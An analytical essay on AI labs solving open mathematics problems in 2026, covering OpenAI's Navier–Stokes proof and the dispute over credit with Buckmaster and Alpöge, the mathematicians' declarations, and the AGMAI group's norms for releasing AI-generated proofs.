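The rules were clearer than in 2025. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reported that companies got the problems only after the students had sat the exam, and had to submit their answers by a deadline. According to Xiaohongshu, the rules banned all human help during the test, and the IMO's organisers graded the answers. These arrangements dealt with several of the coordinators' complaints from 2025.

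The students probably didn't get a larger share of the attention than before. Newspapers in several countries carried the story within days, and Estado de Minas' *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026) led with AI catching up with humans. It is unclear whether the organisers had again asked companies to wait.

Such a request would have had less effect by then. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported on LinkedIn that each had scored 42 out of 42. Anyone with access to the models could run this test without the IMO's cooperation.

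## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the dispute over its timing

In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent most of a year on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's own tools. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about them. They and OpenAI disagree about how much the company gained from their work and how it treated them.

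### The results of May and August

OpenAI had already announced two sets of results from unreleased models that year. On 20 May, OpenAI (2026) reported that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about points on a plane. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians thought a kind of square grid was nearly the best arrangement, so the maximum number of pairs would grow only slightly faster than *n*. The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number, and Will Sawin of Princeton showed that δ can be 0.014. Even with δ this small, the new arrangements beat the grid by any given factor when there are enough points.

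The company found the proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems. Outside mathematicians checked it and wrote a companion paper to explain it. Quanta Magazine (2026) called it the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and noted that people substantially improved the result within weeks. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, one mathematician said that the literature contained very similar ideas that "weren't credited".

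On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, this time from an early version of the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, at an existing model's public prices. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) Senén Barro of the University of Santiago de Compostela, in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*, compared this to a lottery winner counting only the price of the winning ticket. OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had tried. If it had tried 500 at $200 each, the ten successes would have cost $100,000.

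OpenAI said in its announcement that the ten problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that this was wrong for two of the most exciting problems. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said the sphere-packing proof depended on an argument that OpenAI's paper had presented as new but that came from his own 2016 paper. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge said the group theory proof combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper, and he blamed "the big PR machine" for the announcement. OpenAI corrected the wording and promised small updates to the paper.

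### What the Navier–Stokes proof shows

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, treating a fluid as continuous instead of tracking its molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must continue to, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a *singularity* or blow-up. Viscosity, the friction inside a fluid, tends to smooth the motion out, so it was far from obvious that a blow-up could happen.

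OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a three-dimensional fluid that starts at rest and develops a singularity when a smooth outside force pushes it. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches "like spaghetti". The vortex speeds up as it shrinks, but its energy stays finite. The force has to stay smooth while the speed grows without bound, because an infinitely strong push would have made the problem trivial. The proof achieves this by making several terms in the equations enormous but almost exactly cancelling.

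Charles Fefferman's official problem description for the Clay Institute allows four answers. Versions A and B say that smooth solutions always exist, and C and D say that they can break down. OpenAI's system proved C and D using a smooth outside force, which both versions permit. The proof doesn't cover a fluid with no force acting on it. The result also has no immediate practical use, because real fluids consist of molecules. OpenAI published a Lean version of the proof with the 166-page paper.

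Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had opened the way to this kind of proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that their method builds a singularity from an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution. By 2023 they had used the method to produce a blow-up in a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. But the combined layers needed a rough force, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth one. Buckmaster and Alpöge got past this obstacle for the Euler equations, and OpenAI's agents did so for Navier–Stokes.

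### What happened when

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | After nearly a year of slow progress, Buckmaster and Alpöge find their Euler proof with the help of AI models |
| 22 August | They have a version checked in Lean, and start turning it into a readable paper |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and launches its agents |
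| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumour |
| 5 September | The agents finish the Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first ones started |
| 6 September | OpenAI completes the Lean check, contacts Alpöge and speaks to Buckmaster |
| 7 September, just before midnight | Buckmaster publishes the pair's results and a statement about OpenAI |
| 8 September | OpenAI describes its proof on a press call, then publishes it |

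OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Separate groups of agents got different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, including all four official ones. Nearly 100 agents first solved an easier problem in about 50 hours by showing that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They also passed the best ideas from one group to another and switched to a newer version of the model when it was ready. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once.

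OpenAI executives told reporters that the effort had cost "millions of dollars" (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*). The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) puts the price of those tokens at $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public rates. At the same rates, the 130 billion tokens that went into Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's own costs were presumably lower than its prices.

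### The calls on 6 September

Buckmaster says he wrote to OpenAI on 3 September because a rumour that Anthropic had solved a major problem seemed to be about him. He explained that he and Alpöge were working together independently of their employers and would soon post their results. An OpenAI mathematician replied, offering computing power and asking for details so that they could avoid competing. The reply, as Buckmaster quotes it, didn't mention that OpenAI's agents had already been at work for two days, though the mathematician may not have known.

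Three days later Buckmaster had two calls with OpenAI. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, was on both, and Alpöge was on neither. Buckmaster says he asked when OpenAI had sent its first prompt and eventually learned that it had done so within the past few days, after news of his work had reached the company. He had been putting his drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for the whole project, so he asked whether the model had seen them. OpenAI told him it had not looked up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

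According to Buckmaster, OpenAI made two proposals. It could wait for him and Levent Alpöge to publish their Euler result, then release its own proof the next day, or Buckmaster could write the Navier–Stokes paper himself, without Alpöge. He says Bubeck "twice asserted that he wanted Levent removed from authorship". Buckmaster turned down both and said he would go public if OpenAI went ahead. Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?"

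The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* describes posts in which Bubeck gave his version. He said he had "never ever" asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. According to him, the discussion was about rewriting OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author, and he thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to write up OpenAI's work. He also said the pair had admitted to using internal Anthropic models, so he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic. He said he asked about Buckmaster's career only after Buckmaster had threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. He apologised for an "extremely poor choice of words" and said he had withdrawn the remark immediately.

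Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his staff had acted with "integrity and generosity throughout". He said they had offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that the pair should get the prize.

Although the two accounts of the authorship offer differ, in both of them Buckmaster would write a paper about OpenAI's proof without Alpöge. Bubeck's first text message, sent to Alpöge, had promised "all the academic accolades" to both men. So OpenAI was at first willing to honour a rival's employee, but not to have him as an author. Bubeck said he had also thought of giving the pair access to the internal model, but didn't know how to do that with someone from Anthropic. That was a sensible worry about access but a poor reason to keep Alpöge off the paper, since he could have helped to write it using the proof, which OpenAI was about to publish. OpenAI may not have wanted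 a competitor's name on its biggest result.

### Four allegations

Critics quickly merged several accusations into one story, in which OpenAI took the pair's proof from their private files. The evidence for some of these accusations is much stronger than for others.

The evidence is weakest for the use of private data. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it was public, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it adds that it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped to improve its models. Buckmaster pointed out that OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, nearly two weeks after his breakthrough, and asked whether it was ethical to use a customer's data to scoop the customer. The dates make this possible but don't show that it happened, because a lab can train a model on data it collected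 months earlier.

Whether OpenAI could have trained on the pair's work depends largely on what kind of account they had. OpenAI says it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, but it may use what people type into personal accounts unless they opt out. The Next Web listed the products and plans the pair had used among the facts still missing. OpenAI could help settle the question by checking, with the pair's consent, whether their sessions were eligible for training. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, found no evidence by 13 September that the model had been trained on the pair's private work. Buckmaster said he did not know whether it had and was "not accusing anyone of anything".

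Comparing the proofs doesn't settle the dispute either. OpenAI says they differ significantly, and the two Euler results are different theorems, since the pair's fluid has an outside force and OpenAI's doesn't. But Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reported that the Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to the pair's. After starting to read it, Alpöge thought it looked more like another Euler proof that he and Buckmaster had found, according to eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), a collection of posts from the dispute. A resemblance to a proof they had kept private would be more suspicious than a resemblance to one they had published, but it could also arise innocently, because both teams were building on the same published work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

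A second mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, has made a similar complaint. He co-wrote the 2019 paper behind the August result in group theory and had spent months discussing related ideas with ChatGPT. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he asked OpenAI in August whether those chats had entered the training data or been available to the system. Mark Sellke of OpenAI answered in one line that this had not happened. After reading OpenAI's more cautious statement about Navier–Stokes, Thom called that answer dishonest in hindsight. He had turned off training on his chats only on 29 June, and he was surprised that Astra had taken the same unpopular route as he had. He doesn't claim to have proof, but it is hard to see how Sellke could have ruled out an indirect effect in August if OpenAI couldn't do so in September.

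OpenAI admits that it acted on a rumour. Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI tried to trace it and found that none of the people spreading it at OpenAI could name a source outside the company. One version concerned the Hodge conjecture, a Millennium problem in a different part of mathematics. A rumour that vague could have helped OpenAI by suggesting that AI models were now good enough for such problems, but it couldn't have shown anyone how to solve them.

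Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI learned more than this. He knew of almost nobody else trying to use a smooth force, so he took it as a warning sign when he heard that OpenAI's proof was "forced". Kevin Bryan, an economist at the University of Toronto, also wrote that OpenAI had followed a path partly because of rumours about a strategy, but didn't say how he knew. He thought the insinuation about training data was unfair. OpenAI's explanation is that it gave its agents all four official versions of the problem, two of which allow a force. This is plausible, and OpenAI could support it by publishing its prompts with their dates. It says it offered to show the pair all of the prompts.

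There is good evidence that OpenAI raced to solve the problem. Altman wrote that online rumours of a success by Anthropic had prompted the attempt, because his company was "curious if ours could do it too". Mathematicians also race each other, but they usually can't run 10,000 agents on a colleague's problem for a long weekend, and they don't sell that colleague software. The race also did some harm, because Buckmaster and Alpöge hurried out work they had wanted more time to make readable. Buckmaster apologised that one of the three papers "can only be described as AI slop". However, OpenAI offered to let them publish first, and it announced its proof about 12 hours after they had posted theirs.

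The complaint about attribution is partly right. OpenAI's announcement congratulates Buckmaster and Alpöge and recognises them as the first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force. It doesn't mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom Fefferman called the heroes of the story, though the 166-page paper does cite their work. In August, Fournier-Facio had described the same difference between a paper that tried to give credit and an announcement that left it out. The difference matters because far more people see the announcement; OpenAI's post on X had 73.2 million views within five days.

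### Was OpenAI evaluating its model?

OpenAI says it launched the agents to evaluate a new model that was doing unusually well on its benchmarks. A lab with that aim might be expected to test the model on many hard problems under the same conditions and report what it couldn't do, while a lab that wanted to beat a rival would pick the rival's problem and put all its effort into solving it first.

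OpenAI did some of both. It began with all the open Millennium problems, and it reported the tokens for every attempt, which it had not done in August. Readers can infer that the agents had not solved the other five Millennium problems when staff moved them to Navier–Stokes. But OpenAI didn't name the "few other high-impact problems" it had tried. Once Navier–Stokes looked promising, the staff concentrated on it, swapped in a newer version of the model and shared ideas between groups. That was a sensible way to get a proof, but it makes the result harder to interpret as a measurement. Bubeck told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input". He also said that nobody on his team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so the mathematics was probably the model's, although staff managed the project.

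OpenAI's choice of problems is better evidence of its motive. It could have tested the model on thousands of less famous open problems. Millennium problems are also a risky test, since developers learn little if their model fails all of them. OpenAI says it chose them because of a rumour about a competitor. Like DeepMind's commercial explanation for AlphaFold 3, that admission is credible because it is unflattering. OpenAI would probably have tested the model on difficult mathematics that month anyway, but without the rumour it would have had little reason to start with these problems on 1 September.

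OpenAI's speed during the test is weak evidence of self-interest, because researchers want to know quickly how good a model is while they are still training it. Its speed afterwards is harder to explain as evaluation. By 6 September OpenAI had its proof and a successful Lean check, so it could learn little more about the model by publishing within two days. In its announcement, OpenAI also said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of AI progress. That is a legitimate aim, and pursuing it is also good publicity for OpenAI. An announcement a month later would have served that aim almost as well.

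The press call served publicity more directly. Reporters heard about the proof before anyone outside the company could read it, which Stan (2026) complained about in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. Buckmaster and Alpöge, by contrast, had posted Lean files along with their papers. But Buckmaster's accusations had been public for about half a day by the time of the call, and Bubeck used it to answer them. OpenAI might therefore have wanted to talk to reporters that day even if it cared nothing for headlines, though it could have posted the proof first.

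OpenAI's decision not to claim the Millennium Prize shows little about its motives. The $1 million prize is less than OpenAI spent, and TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* notes that the Clay Institute requires publication in an approved outlet and at least two years of scrutiny before it considers an award. The offers to Buckmaster are better evidence of goodwill, since OpenAI could have published without speaking to him. But OpenAI gave up little by making them, because even if the pair had received all the academic honours, the public would still have heard that OpenAI's model had solved the problem.

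OpenAI would have risked more by giving Buckmaster and Alpöge the weeks they wanted. They already had an unverified proof for a somewhat easier version of Navier–Stokes, so they might have solved the full problem themselves, and OpenAI would have lost first place to a team that included an Anthropic employee. An offer to wait that long would have been strong evidence that OpenAI put the mathematicians' interests ahead of its own, but neither side has described such an offer.

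Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, had warned of a different harm in the days before the announcement, using Navier–Stokes as his example of how an AI solution could damage a field. He argued that trying to solve such a problem produces new mathematics for decades, and that there is "a substantial opportunity cost" in turning the problem into a viral post about benchmark progress. This harm would have been much the same if OpenAI had never heard of Buckmaster, and it became a central concern of the declaration that 25 Fields medallists issued later that month.

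## What mathematicians asked of AI labs in 2026

On 21 September 2026, thirteen days after it published its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI announced that the same internal model had solved more than 100 other long-standing open problems "across most areas of mathematics". It did not publish the solutions. In the announcement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, OpenAI said it was working with AGMAI, a new independent group of mathematicians, on how to review and communicate such results. Thousands of mathematicians had already signed declarations about AI that summer, but neither of the two main ones explained what a lab should do with a hundred unpublished proofs.

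### What the announcement did to people working on the problems

A mathematician who read the announcement couldn't tell whether her own problem was one of the hundred that OpenAI had solved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI might have tried any of 2,000 well-known problems, and that one person was working on each. Each person then had a 5 percent chance of working on a solved problem. If all 2,000 had carried on, 100 would have wasted their time, and if all had stopped to wait for the proofs, 1,900 would have stopped unnecessarily. A list of the solved problems would have prevented both.

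A list can also mislead people, because some AI proofs are wrong. OpenAI withdrew three proofs soon after it released them in October, and a mathematician who had stopped working on one of those problems because of a list would have stopped needlessly. OpenAI could have reduced this risk by listing only problems whose proofs had passed a Lean check.

Anyone with a nearly finished proof had a reason to release it quickly, as Buckmaster and Alpöge had done two weeks before. Doctoral students had more to lose than professors, since a student who has spent two years on one problem can't easily move to another. The uncertainty lasted 15 days, until OpenAI published on 6 October. Because it was so short, most people probably suffered more from worry than from lost work, but nobody knew in September how long it would last.

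The early notice had some value because people could put off starting a long project on a famous problem, and AGMAI could ask the field for its views before the proofs came out.

OpenAI said that the model's pace had surprised its own mathematicians, who had begun to discuss how to inform the field so that it could prepare and adapt. The company added that mathematical discoveries can have many applications, so the responsible use of such models also matters outside mathematics. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *OpenAI рассказала, как будет работать с независимой группой математиков* that the company cited the Fields medallists' declaration and called its work with the group a first step. It planned to ask the group how significant new results were, how to prepare them for publication and how to present them.

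These are good reasons to wait for advice, but OpenAI also had a selfish one. Mathematicians had criticised how it credited other people's work in August and September, and a third bad release would have made them trust it less. OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by waiting, because it had already announced how many problems it had solved, though a rival might still have published some of the solutions first.

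### The Leiden Declaration

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June, came out of a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. About 60 people attended, including philosophers and historians as well as mathematicians. A working group of 16 then spent eight months on the text, with comments from the wider field. More than 2,600 people have signed it.

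The working group began with what it thought mathematicians value. A proof should give certainty and explain why a result is true. Named people should take credit and responsibility. Anyone should in principle be able to check an argument, specialists should judge work by shared standards, and mathematicians should choose their own questions. The declaration describes a threat to each of these values. For example, models produce convincing but wrong proofs and repeat other people's ideas without crediting them. Companies may also draw researchers towards problems that suit their systems.

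The Leiden Declaration addresses most of its recommendations to mathematicians, their professional bodies and governments. These include disclosing the use of AI in papers, funding public research laboratories that don't depend on industry, and giving mathematicians legal help when they negotiate with companies. The declaration asks much less of the companies. Their collaborations with mathematicians should meet the standards that mathematicians expect of colleagues, and their employees should be free to speak openly about company policy. The working group observed that mathematicians had a recognised voice in public policy but no comparable role in corporate decisions.

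The Leiden Declaration makes a paper's human authors responsible for its correctness and citations. This left a gap by September, because the declaration doesn't explain what to do with a proof that has no human author and that nobody yet understands.

In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman objected that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values. He thought mathematicians should focus on new standards for tenure, attribution and publication, and ways to evaluate machine-generated results. He is right that a field can keep its values while changing its customs, but some customs are hard to replace. A hiring committee that stopped counting papers would need another way to compare candidates, and nobody has agreed on one.

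### The Fields medallists' argument

Tao (2026) posted a second declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September, three days after OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof. He signed it with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. It followed about a week of discussion, and Tao regretted that the group had not had time to consult more widely, as the Leiden working group had. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by 22 September.

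The argument has six steps:

1. Mathematicians want to understand shapes, numbers and natural phenomena. Solving problems is a tool for this, and a sign that it is happening.
2. It used to be a reliable sign. Whoever solved a famous problem nearly always had a new idea, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until a student could learn it from a textbook.
3. AI systems can now solve such problems without anyone going through that process. A company that uses problems as a benchmark is therefore pursuing the sign without the understanding.
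4. Companies announce solutions in a rush, with no time to write them up properly, pick out the new methods or cite earlier work.
5. AI's ideas will become part of mathematics only if willing mathematicians develop them. Mass-produced answers could "destroy fertile ground" from which students and new ideas would have grown.
6. The aims of the companies and the mathematicians are therefore "severely misaligned", and other professions can expect the same trouble.

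The argument depends mostly on its third step, and the evidence for that step is mixed. In May, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about points on a plane. Mathematicians wrote a companion paper to explain the proof and improved the result within weeks, so they learned from an AI proof much as they would have from a human one. But that was a single proof, and it had several experts' full attention. A hundred proofs at once would be harder to absorb, because there are only so many specialists and each can read only so fast. The medallists' worry about pace is better founded than a general claim that AI solutions teach people nothing.

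The declaration is weak on remedies. It calls on companies and mathematicians to address the problem urgently, but doesn't ask either to do anything in particular.

Opinion had moved a long way. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that Tao, who had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video only a few months earlier, now called it "that infamous advertisement". In the same week, other mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics, which they had been planning since before the Navier–Stokes news.

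### Three replies

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind answered, in Proofs and Prompts, that what counts as understanding has always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they don't fully understand, so he thinks building on computer-checked AI proofs would simply give them more tools. If a celebrated problem turns out to need only enough computing power, that is itself a discovery. He compared the change to satellite navigation, which nobody regrets even though it made finding longitude easy after centuries of effort.

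The comparison assumes the point in dispute. Sailors wanted to know where they were, and most didn't care how the method worked, whereas the medallists say mathematicians mainly want to know how it works. Nguyen's point about undigested theorems is stronger, although in those cases somebody usually understood the proof and could answer questions about it.

M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, agreed with the medallists about understanding but was "completely dissatisfied" with their declaration. He wrote in Proofs and Prompts that of course companies have different goals, and that complaining about it makes mathematicians look naive. He also thought mathematicians had helped create the problem. Universities judge postdocs by their publication lists, and departments count papers and citations. He argued that it would be strange to spend decades building institutions that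 reward output and then blame machines for being good at producing it. He thought the twenty-five Fields medallists had wasted a chance to use their influence to push for different rewards.

He is right about the rewards, and they explain much of the harm. If universities paid people to explain theorems, a student whose problem OpenAI had solved could write an excellent thesis about the solution. Other mathematicians soon made the same point. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommended that universities change their incentives as the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work changes, and urged departments to start with hiring and reviews. But universities take years to change their incentives, and a lab can publish a hundred proofs in an afternoon. A lab that knows how universities treat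 a scooped student can't excuse itself by saying universities should treat her better.

Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, didn't sign either declaration. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agreed that people learn from problems they fail to solve. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61, and the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He found that repeatedly taking gaps between *n*th powers always leads to a constant, 1 × 2 × … × *n*. This got him no closer to proving the theorem, but he understood polynomials much better when he was taught about them later.

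Gowers disagrees with the medallists about what mathematics is for. Some mathematicians solve problems to understand, while others seek understanding to solve problems, and he counts himself among the many who don't fit the medallists' description. He worried that the declaration tells these people their temperament is wrong, and that the field will split into hostile camps. He still thinks mathematics is in a crisis.

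Gowers's view does not help the labs' case, because someone who does mathematics mainly for the pleasure of solving problems loses more when a machine solves them first than someone who would be content to read the solution.

### How AGMAI began

OpenAI responded to the medallists' declaration by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They declined and, with OpenAI's agreement, set up their own group and invited others to join. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists the nine members as François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Wood told The Harvard Crimson that the members "didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI" and wanted to be able to advise any company (*Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group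 Advising AI Companies on Research Standards*, 2026).

The members had taken different positions on AI before they joined. Hairer was one of the 25 medallists, Gowers had refused to sign, and Tillmann had endorsed the Leiden Declaration on behalf of the International Mathematical Union.

No AI company pays the members for this work. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton, provides legal, technical and communications support. According to Darth Sahara, OpenAI accepted that the group could change its membership without asking, offer unsolicited advice and criticise the company in public. The two sides also agreed that the mathematicians would not advise OpenAI on developing its internal mathematical models.

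Several members have some connection to the companies. Gowers disclosed that OpenAI gives him free access to its best public models and sometimes lets him try new ones a few days early, though it has never paid him. Srivastava helped run First Proof, which had accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic but said none of the money went to its directors or editors. These ties are small, and it would be hard to find nine leading mathematicians who knew a lot about the newest models and had no contact with the labs.

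Confidentiality is a more serious limit. Hairer (2026) wrote in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members had signed nothing restricting what they say in public apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements". If OpenAI shows them an unpublished proof, they may be unable to warn a colleague who is wasting her time on the same problem.

### Why join at all?

Hairer thought that nine people couldn't represent a field with such varied and strong opinions, and that whatever they recommended would upset many of their colleagues. He also thought that labs could ignore the advice, and that it would be "very naïve" to believe they wouldn't try to spin it for publicity, with PR operations far larger than the mathematicians' own.

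He joined because he thought refusing would be worse. He had complained about "abject levels of scholarship" in recent releases, and felt he couldn't keep complaining if he wouldn't answer a company that asked how to do better, whether or not it had asked in good faith. Ignoring the labs wouldn't make questions about credit and priority go away. A refusal would also have let OpenAI present mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites. And he had just signed a declaration that called on companies to address the problem, so turning down the first chance to talk to one would have been hypocritical.

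OpenAI could have got good publicity whether he said yes or no, so publicity was a poor reason for him to refuse. Publishing the recommendations also gives mathematicians some protection against spin, because anyone can compare what OpenAI does with what AGMAI asked for.

In a comment on Hairer's post, the mathematician Jerome Buzzi doubted that advising AI companies was useful. He said they could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had been "interested in the slightest". He thought mathematicians would do better to organise themselves and work out what the new tools mean for them.

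OpenAI had hired mathematicians, but its August announcement still left out earlier work, an omission Fournier-Facio blamed on the company's publicity staff. Mathematicians inside or outside a company can lose an argument with such staff, but only the outsiders can say so in public. Buzzi's other point is harder to answer, because nine busy people who spend time on OpenAI's releases have less time for students or hiring rules.

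Some mathematicians would have refused to talk to a lab. Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip* describes a conference in August where some participants supported "total opposition" to AI and others were ready for a moratorium. But all four colleagues who had lunch with the blog's author one day subscribed to commercial AI services and used them in their research. He thought almost everyone there hated the AI industry, whatever they felt about the technology.

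### The request to stop

AGMAI published its recommendations on 29 September, eight days after OpenAI's announcement. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* opens with a request that labs stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models that outsiders can't use. The agreement with OpenAI had excluded advice on developing internal models. The members still made a request close to what the company had said it didn't want to discuss, which is decent evidence of their independence.

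Labs would find this request the hardest to grant because they would lose a way to measure their models during training. It is also the only request that would prevent a lab from solving a student's problem with a system she cannot use. The other recommendations deal with what happens after a lab has solved a problem.

The Association for Human Mathematics went further after OpenAI published its proofs in October. It condemned the release and wrote, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) imagined the English mathematician G. H. Hardy writing the same thing to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of new identities. The joke is partly fair, since mathematicians rarely ask permission to prove theorems. But Ramanujan wasn't using the theorems to sell anything, and he didn't send so many that Hardy's colleagues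 had to drop their own work. Despite the joke, Aaronson wants mathematicians to keep pressing the companies to behave better.

### What the survey can support

More than 600 people answered AGMAI's survey, and the group says a "clear plurality" of them, which may be less than half, supported its recommendations. Respondents chose to take part and replied within about a week, and people who object on principle to advising labs had less reason to do so. AGMAI promised not to publish replies without permission, so outsiders can't check the count.

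The survey also covered only one situation, in which OpenAI had announced many results without details, while the recommendations apply to any lab with a strong model. Mathematicians who wanted a hundred hidden proofs released quickly might not want the same from a lab that had found one proof and was still checking it. The replies are a useful source of complaints and ideas, but they can't show what most mathematicians think.

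### Two routes to publication

*Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* separates results that somebody understands from those that nobody understands. If a mathematician fully understands a proof and takes responsibility for it, she should follow the field's usual customs by posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks in which colleagues can question her.

When a lab publishes a proof that nobody understands yet, AGMAI asks it to meet five technical norms and then help pay for people to understand the result. Under each norm, the lab would do work or accept a loss that would otherwise fall on other people.

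| What the lab should do | Who bears the cost if it doesn't | What the lab gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Search the literature, cite earlier ideas and produce a readable paper | Specialists, who have to trace the sources and rewrite the proof | Computing and staff time |
| Deposit the paper in a scholarly repository that no lab controls | Readers, who can't be sure which version they are citing | The ability to correct mistakes quietly |
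| Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost | Researchers who want to know how the model found the proof | Some secrecy about its methods |
| Formalize the proof as far as possible and state what remains unchecked | Referees, who have to check more of it by hand | Computing time, and perhaps a few days |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Students and funders, who misjudge what AI can do | A more impressive headline |

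The first norm benefits everyone, because a lab can have a model search the literature once, while a hundred readers would each have to do it for themselves. AGMAI accepts that current models may not reach a mathematician's standard of citation or writing, but says that a lab must still do the best its models can. The medallists had complained about rushed releases, while AGMAI asks labs to release significant results as soon as possible. Models can write quickly, which makes it more reasonable to ask labs for both speed and quality.

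For formalized proofs, AGMAI asks for a "challenge file", which contains the theorem's formal statement without the proof. A program called comparator can then confirm that the lab's Lean proof establishes exactly that statement. A specialist checking what the statement means has only a short file to read. If a full Lean version would take too long, the lab can publish without one and say so.

The norm on prompts and reasoning is a compromise. AGMAI asks labs only for a summary of the model's reasoning, which reveals less to rivals than the full text would, but encourages them to release the original outputs too.

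The norm on failures leaves a lab some room to inflate its success rate, because the lab decides which problems were of "comparable difficulty". Suppose it tried 1,000 problems and solved 100. If it judges that only 200 of the 900 failures were comparable, it can report 100 successes out of 300. A count of every problem it tried would be harder to manipulate.

AGMAI's advice covers prompts and failures only for proofs that nobody understands. A lab could therefore follow the advice and still keep its failures private by having an employee learn each proof and publish it in the ordinary way. Mathematicians might not mind, because the employee would have to answer questions about the proof.

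### Why AGMAI warned against marketing

AGMAI strongly recommended that labs not treat mathematical results as "marketing vehicles to promote their models", because doing so ignores the harm to mathematicians. A lab competing for attention saves time by skipping citations. Its publicity staff also have a reason to describe a proof as more original than it is. The Leiden Declaration had warned in June that crediting the people whose ideas the model used makes the model look less impressive.

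A lab will get publicity from solving a famous problem however modestly it behaves, and AGMAI can't prevent that. AGMAI's warning against advertising is also hard to apply, because nobody can say exactly when an announcement becomes an advertisement. Its other requests are easier to check, since anyone can see whether a paper has a citation or a repository has a copy. The warning would have been more useful if it had included a rule, such as a ban on announcing theorems alongside a new product.

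### Money and access

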